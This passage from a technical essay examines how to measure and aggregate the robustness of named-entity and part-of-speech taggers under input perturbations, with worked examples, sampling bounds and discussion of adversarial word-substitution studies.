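The F1 drop has the weakness that gains offset losses. Otmakhova and colleagues avoid this with a score they call unrobustness, U:

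U = (100/N) Σᵢ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

For NER, oᵢ is the entity-level F1 of original sentence i, mᵢ is the F1 of its changed version, and N is the number of pairs. A rise in F1 counts as much as a fall. They argue that a model which gets a sentence right only after a rewording still depends too much on its wording. Their test with names from under-represented regions had the highest average U for NER, 25.8 per cent over eight models. In most cases the new names were easier for the models to recognise, so the F1 drop on the same sentences could have been negative.

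U still misses some changes. If a tagger corrects one entity and mislabels another in the same sentence, F1 can stay the same, and the sentence pair then adds nothing to U. The same happens if an incorrect location label becomes an incorrect person label. F1 is also undefined (0/0) when a sentence has no entities and the tagger reports none, so the experimenter has to choose a value. Setting it to 1 is reasonable, but a single false entity after the change then lowers the sentence's F1 from 1 to 0.

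### Pass or fail

Some tools score each changed text as a pass or a fail, so that the pass rate can easily be compared with a target. LangTest, an open-source library from the software company John Snow Labs, works this way. A sample report in the company's *Building Responsible Language Models with the LangTest Library* shows that removing punctuation produced 252 passes and 45 failures for an NER model, a pass rate of 85 per cent against a minimum of 75. Changing names to Asian ones produced 169 passes and 110 failures. The report lists this pass rate as 65 per cent, although the counts give 61, and both figures are below that test's minimum of 80.

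John Snow Labs' *Beyond Accuracy*, a guide that compares two taggers for medical text, sets the minimum at 70 per cent for all twelve of its robustness tests. It describes the result as a pass/fail flag for each test but does not define when a single sentence passes. The definition matters. The strictest rule is that no matched token may flip:

pass rate = (1/K) Σₖ 1[fᵢ(xₖ) = fᵢ(x) for every matched token i]

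Only the third change in the worked example would pass. A more lenient rule could check only the entities that the tagger found in the original. If a change made the tagger label "yesterday" as an organisation but changed no other labels, the sentence would fail under the strict rule and pass under the lenient one. Readers therefore need to know which rule was used to interpret a pass rate of, say, 85 per cent.

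Long sentences are also more likely to fail. If each token had a 2 per cent chance of flipping, independently of the others, 82 per cent of ten-token sentences would pass the strict rule but only 45 per cent of forty-token sentences would. A sentence with one flip also gets the same result as a sentence with six. The format is still useful for finding faults. KDnuggets' *Beyond Accuracy* (2023), a tutorial on LangTest's predecessor, shows how to filter the stored results and read a sample of the failures. This is often the quickest way to notice that a perturbation has changed which label is correct.

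### Whether any change does harm, and how small it can be

The attack success rate concerns the existence of a harmful change, not its frequency. For entities, it is

attack success rate = (entities right on the original and wrong on at least one change) / (entities right on the original)

A search over the five changes above would find a harmful one for "Maria Lopez", for "Siemens" and for "Munich". The success rate would be 100 per cent (3/3), even though no token has a flip rate above 0.4. The flip rate estimates how often ordinary variation changes a label, while the success rate matters more if somebody is trying to change it. Trying more changes cannot lower the success rate, so the rate means little without the number of attempts.

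A related score records the smallest change that makes a token flip:

eᵢ = min{ d(x, x′) : fᵢ(x′) ≠ fᵢ(x) }

where d is a distance such as the number of character edits. In the example, "siemens" is one edit away from the original, "joinde" is two and "Augsburg" for "Munich" is seven. The smallest known values are therefore 1 for "Siemens", 2 for "Maria" and 7 for "Munich". These are only upper limits, because a sixth change might flip "Munich" with a single edit. The choice of distance matters too, since all three changes replace exactly one word.

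### Changes in probability

The fall in the probability of the correct label yᵢ also records shifts that are too small to cause a flip:

Δpᵢ = p(yᵢ | x) − p(yᵢ | x′)

Suppose a tagger's probabilities for "Siemens" are 0.90 for organisation, 0.06 for location and 0.04 for O, and that a change turns them into 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The label stays the same, but Δp is 0.35. If nobody knows the correct label, the experimenter can use the original prediction in its place or compare the whole distributions. Namysl and colleagues do the latter with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new one and adds up the results:

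KL = Σⱼ p(j | x) log[ p(j | x) / p(j | x′) ]

For "Siemens", the divergence is 0.32 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two versions gives 0.50, so a study has to state which direction it used. Namysl and colleagues use the divergence in training to penalise a tagger whose probabilities shift under noise, but it works equally well as a measurement.

Not every tagger supplies suitable probabilities. A conditional random field chooses the best sequence of labels as a whole, so the label it gives a token may not be that token's most probable one. A large language model that writes a list of names gives probabilities for the words of its answer, not for "Siemens" being B-ORG or O. In such cases, the flip may be all the experimenter can observe directly.

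### How the flip rate relates to accuracy

The flip rate and the change in accuracy describe the same comparisons, and a short calculation shows why they can differ so much. Assume that the correct labels do not change. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the label goes from right to wrong, b the share in which it goes from wrong to right, and c the share in which it goes from one wrong label to another. Let s be the share that is right both times. Accuracy is s + a on the original texts and s + b on the changed ones, so

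change in accuracy = (s + b) − (s + a) = b − a

flip rate = a + b + c

The flip rate exceeds the size of the accuracy change by 2 × min(a, b) + c. The first term covers corrections and new errors that cancel out in the accuracy change, and c covers moves from one wrong label to another. When each answer is either right or wrong, Otmakhova and colleagues' U, expressed as a share, equals a + b.

In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) gave four language models 100 classification items from each of three datasets, on biomedical research, clinical reasoning and attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. One perturbation added a false health claim and a warning that evidence did not support it. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano each changed about 19.5 per cent of their answers, but accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for Qwen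 and 8 for GPT-4.1-nano.

Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-nano changed more correct answers to wrong ones, while Qwen more often changed one wrong answer to another. The published totals are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. The table shows several invented splits, as percentages of items, that all fit the published figures.

| | Right to wrong (a) | Wrong to right (b) | Wrong to wrong (c) | Flip rate | Change in accuracy |
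|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12 | 4 | 3.5 | 19.5 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as Zhao and Yang suggest | 9 | 3 | 7.5 | 19.5 | −6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, another possibility | 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 19.5 | −6 |

In the last row, Qwen changes as many correct answers to wrong ones as GPT-4.1-nano does, and switches less often from one wrong answer to another. It loses less accuracy only because it corrects more mistakes. Publishing a, b and c would settle the question. The gap between the models is also only 2 percentage points, or six answers out of 300.

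*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to separate the kinds of change. It tests six language models on multiple-choice tasks in French, with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. Each of the 3,360 test questions had a lightly and a heavily altered version, and the heavy version included all the light version's edits. At the heavier level, the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, changed 11.52 per cent of its answers. Of all its answers, 5.30 per cent went from right to wrong, 3.96 per cent from wrong to right, and 2.26 per cent from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy therefore fell by 5.30 − 3.96 = 1.34 points, and about nine answers changed for each net correct answer lost.

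Both studies are about classification. In tagging, the identity holds for the share of tokens with the right label, but not for F1. If a token's label changes from the wrong entity type to O, and O is also wrong, token accuracy stays the same, but F1 can rise because a false entity is removed. A tagging study that reports F1 should therefore also report a, b and c for the tokens, preferably excluding tokens correctly labelled O in both versions.

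### Flips and near-ties

A label changes when another label becomes more probable, so the outcome depends on both the strength of the disturbance and the label's original margin. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities on the original text. In the "Siemens" example, it was 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, and the label stayed the same despite a large shift. With a margin of 0.02, a tiny shift could have changed it.

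Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers to the original questions into four equal groups by margin. The lowest-margin group contained between 63 and 97 per cent of the flips from right to wrong, depending on the model and the strength of the changes, compared with about 25 per cent if margins made no difference. Gemma-3-4B had the lowest share, and the other five models always had at least 83 per cent.

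Near-ties only partly explain the flips, because the questions that flipped also had larger shifts. For Qwen3-8B at the heavier level, the correct answer's lead in log score fell by an average of 0.11 across all questions and 1.14 across the 115 that went from right to wrong. Some of this difference is inevitable, since a question can go from right to wrong only if its shift is larger than its original lead.

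A flip rate therefore depends on both how far a model's scores move and how many of its decisions were close to begin with. Suppose typos shift the scores of two taggers by the same amount, but one is tested mostly on famous companies and the other mostly on obscure ones. The tagger tested on obscure companies will probably produce more flips, because more of its decisions were close. Probability-based scores can detect a shift even when it is too small to change the label, and they need fewer examples because every token contributes to the measurement.

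Comparing models by the change in probability, Δp, is difficult because models express confidence on different scales. At the heavier level, Gemma-3-27B changed 5.36 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-32B changed 4.49 per cent, so Qwen was more stable by flips. But the average probability of the correct answer fell by 0.84 points for Gemma and 1.53 for Qwen, which reverses the order. Overconfidence may explain some of this, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely move unless the underlying scores change a lot. Yu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model, a number that divides its scores before they are converted into probabilities. The best value was 2.38 for Gemma, whose raw probabilities were too extreme, and 0.82 for Qwen, whose raw probabilities were too cautious. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so the flips stay the same when the label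 is simply the highest-scoring one. Comparisons by Δp should therefore use temperatures fitted beforehand on separate, unaltered texts.

Yu and colleagues did not test taggers, and their four equal groups would need adjusting for tagging. Most tokens are labelled O, often with a probability close to 1, so the quarter of tokens with the smallest margins could contain nearly every entity in the test set. It would then be unsurprising to find most of the flips in that quarter. Sorting only the entity tokens by margin would show whether tokens with smaller margins flip more often in tagging too.

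## Combining token scores into one number

The example with Maria Lopez has seven tokens and five changed versions, which makes 35 comparisons, and five of them are flips. Most studies would reduce these comparisons to a single figure. Depending on the method, this figure can range from 11 to 80 per cent.

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 5/35 | 14.3% |
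| All tokens, ignoring the change from I-PER to B-PER | 4/35 | 11.4% |
| Tokens inside entities only | 5/20 | 25.0% |
| Entities with at least one altered label | 4/15 | 26.7% |
| Changed sentences with at least one altered label | 4/5 | 80.0% |
| Tokens that at least one of the changes flips | 4/7 | 57.1% |
| Tokens that the single most damaging change flips | 2/7 | 28.6% |

All of these figures are correct. They differ in the unit counted and in whether they give the average over the five changes or the worst result.

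### How O tokens dilute the average

Let e be the share of tokens that lie inside entities, and let F_ent and F_out be the flip rates inside and outside them. The flip rate over all tokens is then

F = e × F_ent + (1 − e) × F_out

In the example, e is 4/7, F_ent is 25 per cent and F_out is zero, which gives 14.3 per cent. Real texts contain a much smaller share of entity tokens. *Focusing on potential named entities during active label acquisition* (Sapcı, Kemik and colleagues, 2021) reports 17 per cent in CoNLL-2003, 12 per cent in BC5CDR (biomedical texts labelled for chemicals and diseases) and 8 per cent in NCBI-Disease, which labels only diseases. If a tagger flipped a quarter of the entity tokens in each dataset and nothing else, its overall flip rate would be about 4 per cent on CoNLL-2003 and 2 per cent on NCBI-Disease. It would look twice as stable on NCBI-Disease, although it handled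 entity tokens equally badly in both.

Sapcı and colleagues met this problem while choosing sentences to send to annotators. They wanted sentences where the model's uncertainty was high, but when they added it up over all tokens, the many tokens outside entities dominated the total. They therefore gave more weight to tokens that were likely to be part of an entity. For flips, the simplest equivalent is to count only those on entity tokens.

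Counting only entity tokens misses false entities. Suppose one of the five changes also made the tagger label "yesterday" an organisation. The rate over all tokens would rise to 6/35, or 17.1 per cent, while the rate over entity tokens would stay at 25 per cent. Adding every token that becomes an entity to the count could only push the rate up, because each of these is a flip by definition. A separate figure for new false entities, per 100 O tokens, avoids this. It also suits the different uses of a tagger, since a hospital that removes names from records can tolerate a few false entities, but a company that builds a database from the output may not want them.

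Part-of-speech tagging has no O class, so an average over all tokens makes more sense there, but it is still lenient. Manning points out in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* that taggers get credit for every punctuation mark and other unambiguous token. A full stop's tag is also unlikely to change when the input changes slightly, so a separate rate of change for words that can take more than one tag would be more informative.

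### Tokens or whole entities

People who use NER usually want names, which is a reason to count entities. In the example, 4 of 15 entities have a changed label. "Maria Lopez" counts once in the first version, although both its tokens flipped. Whether the change from I-PER to B-PER counts as a flip doesn't affect this count, because "Maria" lost its label anyway.

Counting entities also stops long names from dominating the score, but it gives losing part of a name the same weight as losing all of it. Dirkson and colleagues distinguish attacks that change all of an entity's labels from those that change only some.

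No standard score handles both problems well. *Evaluating Sequence Labeling on the basis of Information Theory* (Amigó, Álvarez-Mellado and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven properties that a score for labelled spans should have and checks the existing scores against them. None has all eleven, and F1 over exact matches has only four. For example, F1 over exact matches doesn't give a token more weight in a shorter name. "York" should matter more in "New York", where it is half the name, than "Mind" does in the film title "Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind".

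A simple compromise is to calculate the share of flipped tokens within each entity and then average over entities. If only types are compared, "Maria Lopez" would count as half altered in the first version, and the example's score would be 3.5/15, or 23.3 per cent. Amigó and colleagues propose a more elaborate score. In its simplest form, it gives 1 for the first token of a name that a system finds, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third, with extra for names of rare types. They designed it to compare a system's output with the correct labels, but an experimenter could measure stability by using the tagger's original output in place of the correct labels.

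The entity flip rate has one advantage over entity-level F1 because it counts each original entity once, whatever the tagger puts in its place, while F1 penalises a shortened name twice. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, advised developers not to optimise NER systems for F1.

### Whole sentences

Counting sentences makes sense if one wrong label can spoil the whole result. Manning argues that this is often the case in part-of-speech tagging, because one bad mistake can mislead a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. The taggers he discusses labelled about 97 per cent of tokens correctly but got every tag right in only 55 to 57 per cent of sentences.

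The earlier pass rates for ten-token and forty-token sentences relied on a simple relation between the two rates. If each token flips independently with probability p, all n tokens keep their labels with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one flip is

S = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sentences average 14.75 tokens in CoNLL-2003 and 25.96 in BC5CDR, according to Sapcı and colleagues. If p were 1 per cent in both and every sentence were of average length, S would be 14 per cent for CoNLL-2003 and 23 per cent for BC5CDR, solely because BC5CDR's sentences are longer.

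Flips are not independent, though, because one typo can change the tagger's labels for several neighbouring words. If flips cluster in a few sentences, fewer sentences are affected than the formula predicts. Without assuming independence, we can say only that for a flip rate of p in sentences of n tokens, S is between p, when every label in the affected sentences flips, and np, when no sentence has more than one flip. S also cannot exceed 100 per cent. For 20-token sentences and a flip rate of 1 per cent, S could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent.

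Errors on unchanged text offer a rough test of the formula, because the same arithmetic applies to them. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, ran six part-of-speech taggers on a newspaper test set whose sentences average 23.7 tokens. Flair, the best, tagged 97.74 per cent of tokens correctly and got 61.1 per cent of sentences entirely right. TnT, the weakest, scored 96.46 and 47.7 per cent. If token errors were independent, 58 and 43 per cent of sentences would be entirely right, so both taggers did better than the formula predicts.

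The gap suggests that errors cluster, but part of it comes from applying the formula to an average sentence length. A tagger with Flair's token accuracy and independent errors would get 58 per cent of sentences right if they all had 24 tokens, but 60 per cent if half had 12 tokens and half had 36. Single sentences show clustering more directly. Gorman and Bedrick quote the headline "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", in which the LAPOS tagger gave five of the seven words the wrong tag, apparently because the capitals made them look like names.

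The effect of length also depends on how the experimenter makes the changes. Long sentences will tend to have more flips, roughly as the formula predicts, if the number of typos grows with the number of words, but they may not if every sentence gets exactly one typo. Suppose that one typo flips one label in 30 per cent of sentences, whatever their length. The sentence score is 30 per cent for both 10-token and 40-token sentences, but the token flip rate is 3 per cent for the short sentences and 0.75 per cent for the long ones. In that design, the token average needs correcting for length, rather than the sentence score.

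A sentence score can leave out some changes in token labels. In *Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2022) study models that find arguments for or against a topic. They combine the token labels into one label per sentence. If a sentence contains both kinds of argument, the kind with more tokens decides the label. One flipped token in a long argument then usually leaves the sentence label unchanged, so a model can look more stable by its sentence score than by its token score.

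The unit can also affect which model scores higher. When the training and test topics were the same, the model that Kamp and colleagues trained on tokens scored 0.698 on token F1, against 0.614 for the one trained on whole sentences. On sentence F1, the sentence model was slightly ahead, by 0.713 to 0.708, although this difference is smaller than the sentence model's variation between training runs. For the six part-of-speech taggers, token and sentence accuracy gave the same ranking, but Flair's lead over TnT was 1.3 percentage points on tokens and 13.4 on sentences.

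### An attack scored both ways

*Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* reports token and sentence success rates for part-of-speech tagging. Its method trains a text generator to rewrite newspaper sentences so that a chosen tagger, the victim, mislabels them. Because a rewritten sentence may need different tags, the experiment uses the tags from two other taggers, Stanford and Senna, as the reference. The token success rate is the share of words on which the victim disagrees with the reference, and the sentence success rate is the share of sentences with at least one such word. Both differ from the attack success rate defined earlier because they include cases the victim already had wrong before the attack.

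| Sentences | Token success rate | Sentence success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, without any attack | 3.2% | 45.7% |
| Baseline attack, which replaces words in one step | 6.5% | 71.6% |
| Trained generator | 14.5% | 89.0% |

The paper gives the generator's gains over the baseline as 8.0 percentage points for tokens and 17.3 for sentences (the rounded figures in the table give 17.4). In percentage points, the improvement is about twice as large for sentences, but as a ratio it is larger for tokens, because the token rate more than doubled while the sentence rate rose by about a quarter. The sentence rate had little room to grow, since the baseline had already reached 71.6 per cent. Not all of the generator's 89 per cent sentence rate is due to the attack, because the victim disagreed with the reference on 45.7 per cent of unaltered sentences.

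The reference tags are also a problem. According to the paper, the figures above treat the tags on which Stanford and Senna agree as correct and leave out sentences on which they disagree. The row for the original sentences cannot have been computed this way. On each sentence, the victim can disagree with zero, one or two of the reference taggers. That number is at least 1 wherever Stanford and Senna disagree with each other, and it would average 2 × 0.457, or 0.914, on the remaining sentences, so the average over all sentences would be at least 0.914. But the paper's separate figures for the two taggers, 30.6 and 35.5 per cent, give an average of only 0.661. The numbers would make sense if a disagreement with either tagger had counted as a success, which is easier to achieve.

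The human evaluation avoids this problem, though it covers only 50 samples. Annotators found errors in 8.1 per cent of words and 52 per cent of sentences for the generator, compared with 1.8 and 16 per cent for the baseline. The generator is still clearly ahead, but its sentence error rate is much lower than 89 per cent.

### What to average first

For a test set of many sentences, the experimenter can pool all the tokens or average the rates of the individual sentences. Suppose a five-token headline has two flips and a 45-token sentence has one. Pooling gives 3/50, or 6 per cent. The sentence rates are 40 and 2.2 per cent, and their average is 21 per cent. Pooling gives every token the same weight, so the long sentence dominates, whereas averaging by sentence gives each token in the headline nine times the weight of a token in the long sentence. Pooling is better for estimating how many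 labels will change in a large body of text. If each sentence is a separate request from a user, the average by sentence is closer to what users experience.

The same choice arises for F1, but it does not always matter. In the Maria Lopez example, pooling the entity counts of the five versions gives an F1 drop of 0.241, and averaging the five separate drops gives 0.240. The results are close because every version contains the same three entities.

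A micro average pools entities of all types, so common types count for more, while a macro average calculates a rate for each type and weights all types equally. Sapcı and colleagues report that the entities in CoNLL-2003 are 33 per cent persons, 28 per cent organisations, 24 per cent locations and 14 per cent miscellaneous names. If a change altered 5 per cent of persons, 10 per cent of organisations, 5 per cent of locations and 40 per cent of miscellaneous names, the micro average would be 11.4 per cent and the macro average 15 per cent.

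The macro average makes a weakness in a rare type easier to notice, but it does not show which type is weak. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that gets 80 of 100 items right but finds only half of those in one small class. Its micro-averaged recall is 80.0 per cent and its macro-averaged recall is 74.4 per cent, but only the separate class figures show which class is weak. Macro averages are also less steady. If a test set has ten entities of one type, a single flip moves that type's rate by 10 points and the macro average over four types by 2.5.

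*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) found that many papers rank systems by a macro score without explaining what the score is expected to show, although the choice of score can affect the findings. One remedy is to report several averages. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) argues that doing so shows whether a model does well under every weighting or only one, and warns that developers can tune a model to whichever weighting a benchmark uses.

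Each kind of change also needs a weight. A program can produce a thousand typos in seconds, but paraphrases checked by people are expensive. If a study pools 1,000 sentences with typos and 50 paraphrases, its overall score will almost entirely reflect the typos. Averaging within each kind first, then across kinds, prevents this, but reporting a separate rate for each kind is better still.

### Averaging the worst cases or finding the worst average

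The figures of 57.1 and 28.6 per cent in the opening table both describe a worst case. To get 57.1 per cent, the experimenter finds the most damaging change for each token separately and then averages over tokens. Four of the seven tokens flip in at least one version. To get 28.6 per cent, the experimenter averages over the tokens of each version and then picks the worst version, which is the first, where two of the seven tokens flip.

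The average of the separate worst cases can never be the lower of the two. Let zᵢₖ be 1 if change k flips token i and 0 otherwise. Then

maxₖ (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢₖ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ zᵢₖ

For any one change, each token's result is at most that token's own worst result, so even the most damaging change has an average no higher than the average of the worst results. The two averages are equal only if a single change flips every token that any of the changes can flip, which no version in the example does. A sentence that combined the typo in "joined" with "siemens" and "Augsburg" might flip all four tokens, but it would be a sixth input with three edits, and the experimenter would have to run the model on it to find out.

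Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues describe the same mistake in proofs of stability in *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), and name part-of-speech tagging and NER among the tasks it affects. Checking each prediction separately and counting the safe ones amounts to assuming that an attacker can use a different input against each prediction, although all the predictions come from one shared input. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) avoids this assumption by defining the attacker's goal as finding the single permitted input that leaves the fewest predictions unchanged.

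The gap between the two figures will usually be wide when each edit affects only the labels near it, because an attacker with a limited number of edits has to choose which part of the text to damage. Schuchardt and colleagues say that a word's entity label depends only on the words around it. This is strictly true for a tagger that reads a fixed window of words, but BERT and similar models read the whole sentence, so one edit can in principle affect any label in it.

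The right order depends on the threat. If someone wants to keep one name in a document from being recognised, only that name matters to them, so the relevant measure is each entity's own worst change. Making the whole output useless has to be done with a single text, so for that threat the right measure is the worst version of the whole sentence.

The order of averaging and taking the maximum also matters across the test set. Suppose typos flip 30 per cent of the tokens in one sentence and none in another of the same length, while synonyms flip none in the first sentence and 20 per cent in the second. Typos are the worst kind of change overall, flipping 15 per cent of tokens on average. An attacker who chose the worst kind for each sentence would flip 25 per cent. A study that reports "worst-case flips" without specifying whether it took the maximum before or after averaging could mean either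 figure.

The threshold for calling a token unstable creates a similar ambiguity. If more than half of the changes must flip a token, the share of unstable tokens in the example is zero, since even "Siemens" flips in only two of the five versions. If one flip is enough, the share is 57.1 per cent.

### Which figures to report together

For NER, the most useful headline figure is the share of entities whose label changes, both overall and for each type. It should be reported with the rate of new false entities, which it does not include. The flip rate over all tokens is useful for comparison with other studies if the share of tokens inside entities is also reported. A sentence score should come with the average sentence length and the number of edits per sentence, and a worst-case score with the number of input changes tried and the point at which the experimenter took the maximum. Entity-level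 F1 before and after the input changes shows whether the flips made the output worse.

Part-of-speech tagging needs fewer figures. A flip rate over all tokens, a flip rate over ambiguous words and a sentence score are enough for most purposes. These results should go in a separate column from NER results, because the two tasks usually use different measures. For instance, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021) reports micro-averaged entity F1 for NER but accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, and a two-point drop means something different in each.

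Raw counts are better than percentages alone, since readers can recombine them. For the Maria Lopez example, a complete entry would fit in a few lines:

- 5 flips in 35 token comparisons, 20 of them inside entities
- 4 of 15 entities altered (persons 1 of 5, organisations 2 of 5, locations 1 of 5)
- no new entities among 15 O tokens
- 4 of 5 changed sentences affected, with seven original tokens and one replaced word or phrase in each
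- 2 of 7 tokens flipped by the most damaging of the five changes
- F1 of 1.00 before the changes and 0.76 after them, pooled over the five versions

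## Sampling changes, searching for the worst one, and proving there is none

The Maria Lopez example had five changed versions, but most definitions of an allowed change permit far more. If ten words in a sentence have five synonyms each, keeping or replacing each word gives 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million texts. An experimenter can sample some of them at random to estimate what share flips a label, search for one that does, or try to prove that none does. A model that looks stable under random sampling can still look fragile under a search.

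### Sampling

Let F be the share of allowed texts in which one token's label flips, and let F̂ be the share among N texts drawn independently and at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more:

Pr(|F̂ − F| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

To keep that chance at or below δ, the experimenter needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, N is 4,794. If 10 per cent of the samples flip the label, the experimenter can report that the true share is between 7.5 and 12.5 per cent, using a method that is wrong at most once in 200 times. N is the same whether the set contains a thousand texts or 60 million. Halving ε quadruples N.

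This guarantee covers one token. To cover every token in a 20-token sentence, the experimenter can divide δ by 20, so that the tokens' chances of error add up to no more than the original δ. N then rises by only about half, to 7,190, because N depends on the logarithm of δ. The same 7,190 texts can be used for all 20 tokens, even though labels in one text depend on each other, because adding up the chances of error does not require independence.

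Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use Hoeffding's bound with the same ε and δ, and draw 5,000 samples per text. They tested classifiers rather than taggers, using BERT and an older recurrent network on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each word had up to five substitutes, and up to a quarter of a text's words could be replaced. On long film reviews, a search found a harmful change for 89.9 per cent of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. But for 90.66 per cent of reviews, BERT gave the right label to more than nine in ten random versions. Harmful changes therefore exist for most reviews, but they are usually a small share of the possible changes.

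Yang and colleagues conclude that such models are usually robust when nobody is attacking them. That conclusion holds only if ordinary writers choose words roughly as the sampling does, which is doubtful. Uniform sampling gives a rare synonym the same weight as a common one, and it mostly draws heavily altered texts. In the ten-word example with at most two replacements, 1,125 of the 1,176 possible texts contain two replacements. An experimenter studying ordinary variation can draw common synonyms and single replacements more often, since Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution if the draws are independent.

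Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when flips are rare. If 50 of 5,000 samples flip a label, it puts the true share between 0 and 3.5 per cent, while an exact binomial interval at the same confidence level runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. If none of the 5,000 flips the label, the true share is below 0.06 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In a set of 60 million texts, up to about 36,000 could still flip the label.

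### Searching

A search uses the model's own scores to decide which change to try next. One success proves that a harmful change exists, provided the correct labels still apply to the changed input, but a failed search doesn't rule one out because a better search might have found it.

Dirkson and colleagues ran such searches on BERT models for NER. They used CoNLL-2003, NCBI-disease, BC5CDR and W-NUT 2017, the last of which contains online discussions with unusual names. For each of these four data sets, they fine-tuned three copies of BERT with different random starting points and averaged the results. They drew 500 test sentences from each data set (487 for NCBI-disease), all with at least one entity and one verb. For every entity that a model had recognised correctly, their program tried to produce one changed sentence in which the model got it wrong.

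The context attack leaves the entities unchanged and replaces other words. The program first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the entity's correct label falls. If the deletion makes the label wrong, it also adds the rise in the wrong label's score. The program then ranks the words by importance and, starting with the most important, tries the synonyms that passed its filters. If any of them makes the whole entity's label wrong, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that does the most damage and moves on to the next word.

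An entity counts as fully wrong if all its words have wrong labels, and as partly wrong if at least half, but not all, do. A change from I to B of the same type is not an error, so "China" still counted as correct in the "Republic of China" example. In the simpler entity attack, the program tries up to 50 replacements of the same type and succeeds if the model mislabels any of them.

| Data set | Entity types | Entities in the sample | Context attack: fully wrong | Context attack: partly wrong | Entity attack: wrong |
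|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 4 | 1,343 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 97.5% |
| W-NUT 2017 | 6 | 787 | 42.2% | 51.6% | 89.5% |
| NCBI-disease | 1 | 897 | 20.2% | 29.3% | 99.2% |
| BC5CDR | 2 | 1,221 | 38.8% | 45.9% | 99.4% |

The lower context figures for NCBI-disease do not show that its model is more stable. NCBI-disease has only one entity type, so a model can fail completely there only by missing the entity, whereas on CoNLL-2003, 52.6 per cent of the full successes gave the entity a wrong type. When only missed entities are counted, the rate is higher on NCBI-disease (20.2 per cent) than on CoNLL-2003 (17.2 per cent).

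The partial success rates are harder to accept, because a one-word name cannot be partly wrong. Names in CoNLL-2003 average about 1.4 words, based on the entity count and Sapcı and colleagues' figure of 17 per cent of tokens belonging to names. At most 40 per cent of names can therefore have more than one word, which is too few for a partial rate of 51 per cent. Names may be longer in the sampled sentences, or the program may have counted word pieces instead of words, so the full success rate is safer to quote.

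The successful changes show what the models relied on. Replacing one word was enough in more than three quarters of cases on the two general data sets. That word was often a verb and usually within a word or two of the entity. Replacing a common word with a rare one, such as "healthy" with "salubrious", worked well. BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, did about as well as BERT on the two biomedical data sets. SciBERT, which has its own scientific vocabulary, did worse, with full success rates of 26.4 and 45.0 per cent. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that this vocabulary may make it more vulnerable to changes in ordinary English words.

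The 97.5 per cent success rate for replaced entities comes from a program that needs the model to fail only once in up to 50 attempts per entity. If a model mislabelled 7 per cent of random replacements, and the attempts were independent, the program would succeed against about 97 per cent of entities. Dirkson and colleagues infer that BERT models cannot recognise entities from context alone. The result does not establish that, because a model could recognise most new names from their context and still get this score. Random replacement without a search gives a better idea of how often new names cause errors. The replacements that fooled the models were also significantly rarer in the training data than the original names, except on CoNLL-2003, where some successes came from changes in capitalisation, as when "NEW YORK" replaced "New York".

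An attack's success rate depends on the search as well as the model. When Dirkson and colleagues removed the ranking of words by importance, full success on CoNLL-2003 fell from 37.3 to 9.5 per cent and partial success from 52.8 to 20.1 per cent, although the models were no more stable. The size of the fall is surprising because the program, as described, works through all the eligible words and the ranking only determines their order. Without the ranking, the program also changed about half as many words, so it may have stopped earlier or succeeded only on the easiest entities.

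Yang and colleagues show the same thing by running three search methods on the same BERT classifier with the same synonyms. On one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler found a harmful change for 33.8 per cent of texts, SemPSO for 60.7 per cent, and their own method for 65.0 per cent. TextFooler commits to one replacement at a time, while Yang and colleagues' method keeps several promising texts at each step and looks ahead to choose the next word. Dirkson and colleagues adapted their context attack from TextFooler, so a stronger search would probably have raised their figure of 36.3 per cent.

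Bad test sentences push the figure the other way. The annotators whose ratings fell after context changes on CoNLL-2003 did not agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.353 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On BC5CDR it was only 0.177, probably because the annotators were linguists who found biomedical sentences hard to judge. Their ratings fell after context changes there too, from 4.43 to 3.86 for one and from 4.78 to 4.35 for the other. The first annotator rated sentences with replaced entities slightly lower still, at 3.85 on average, yet the paper marks only the fall after context changes as significant. With so little agreement, it is hard to say how many successes came from sentences that no reader would find normal.

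### Checking every change in a small set

The simplest proof is to run the model on every allowed text. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five substitutes, there are 100 texts with one replacement, 4,750 with two, 142,500 with three and about 3 million with four. Checking every text with up to two replacements takes about as many runs as Yang and colleagues' 5,000 random samples. For a tagger, this check gives the exact flip rate of every token, finds the most damaging text, and proves which tokens never flip.

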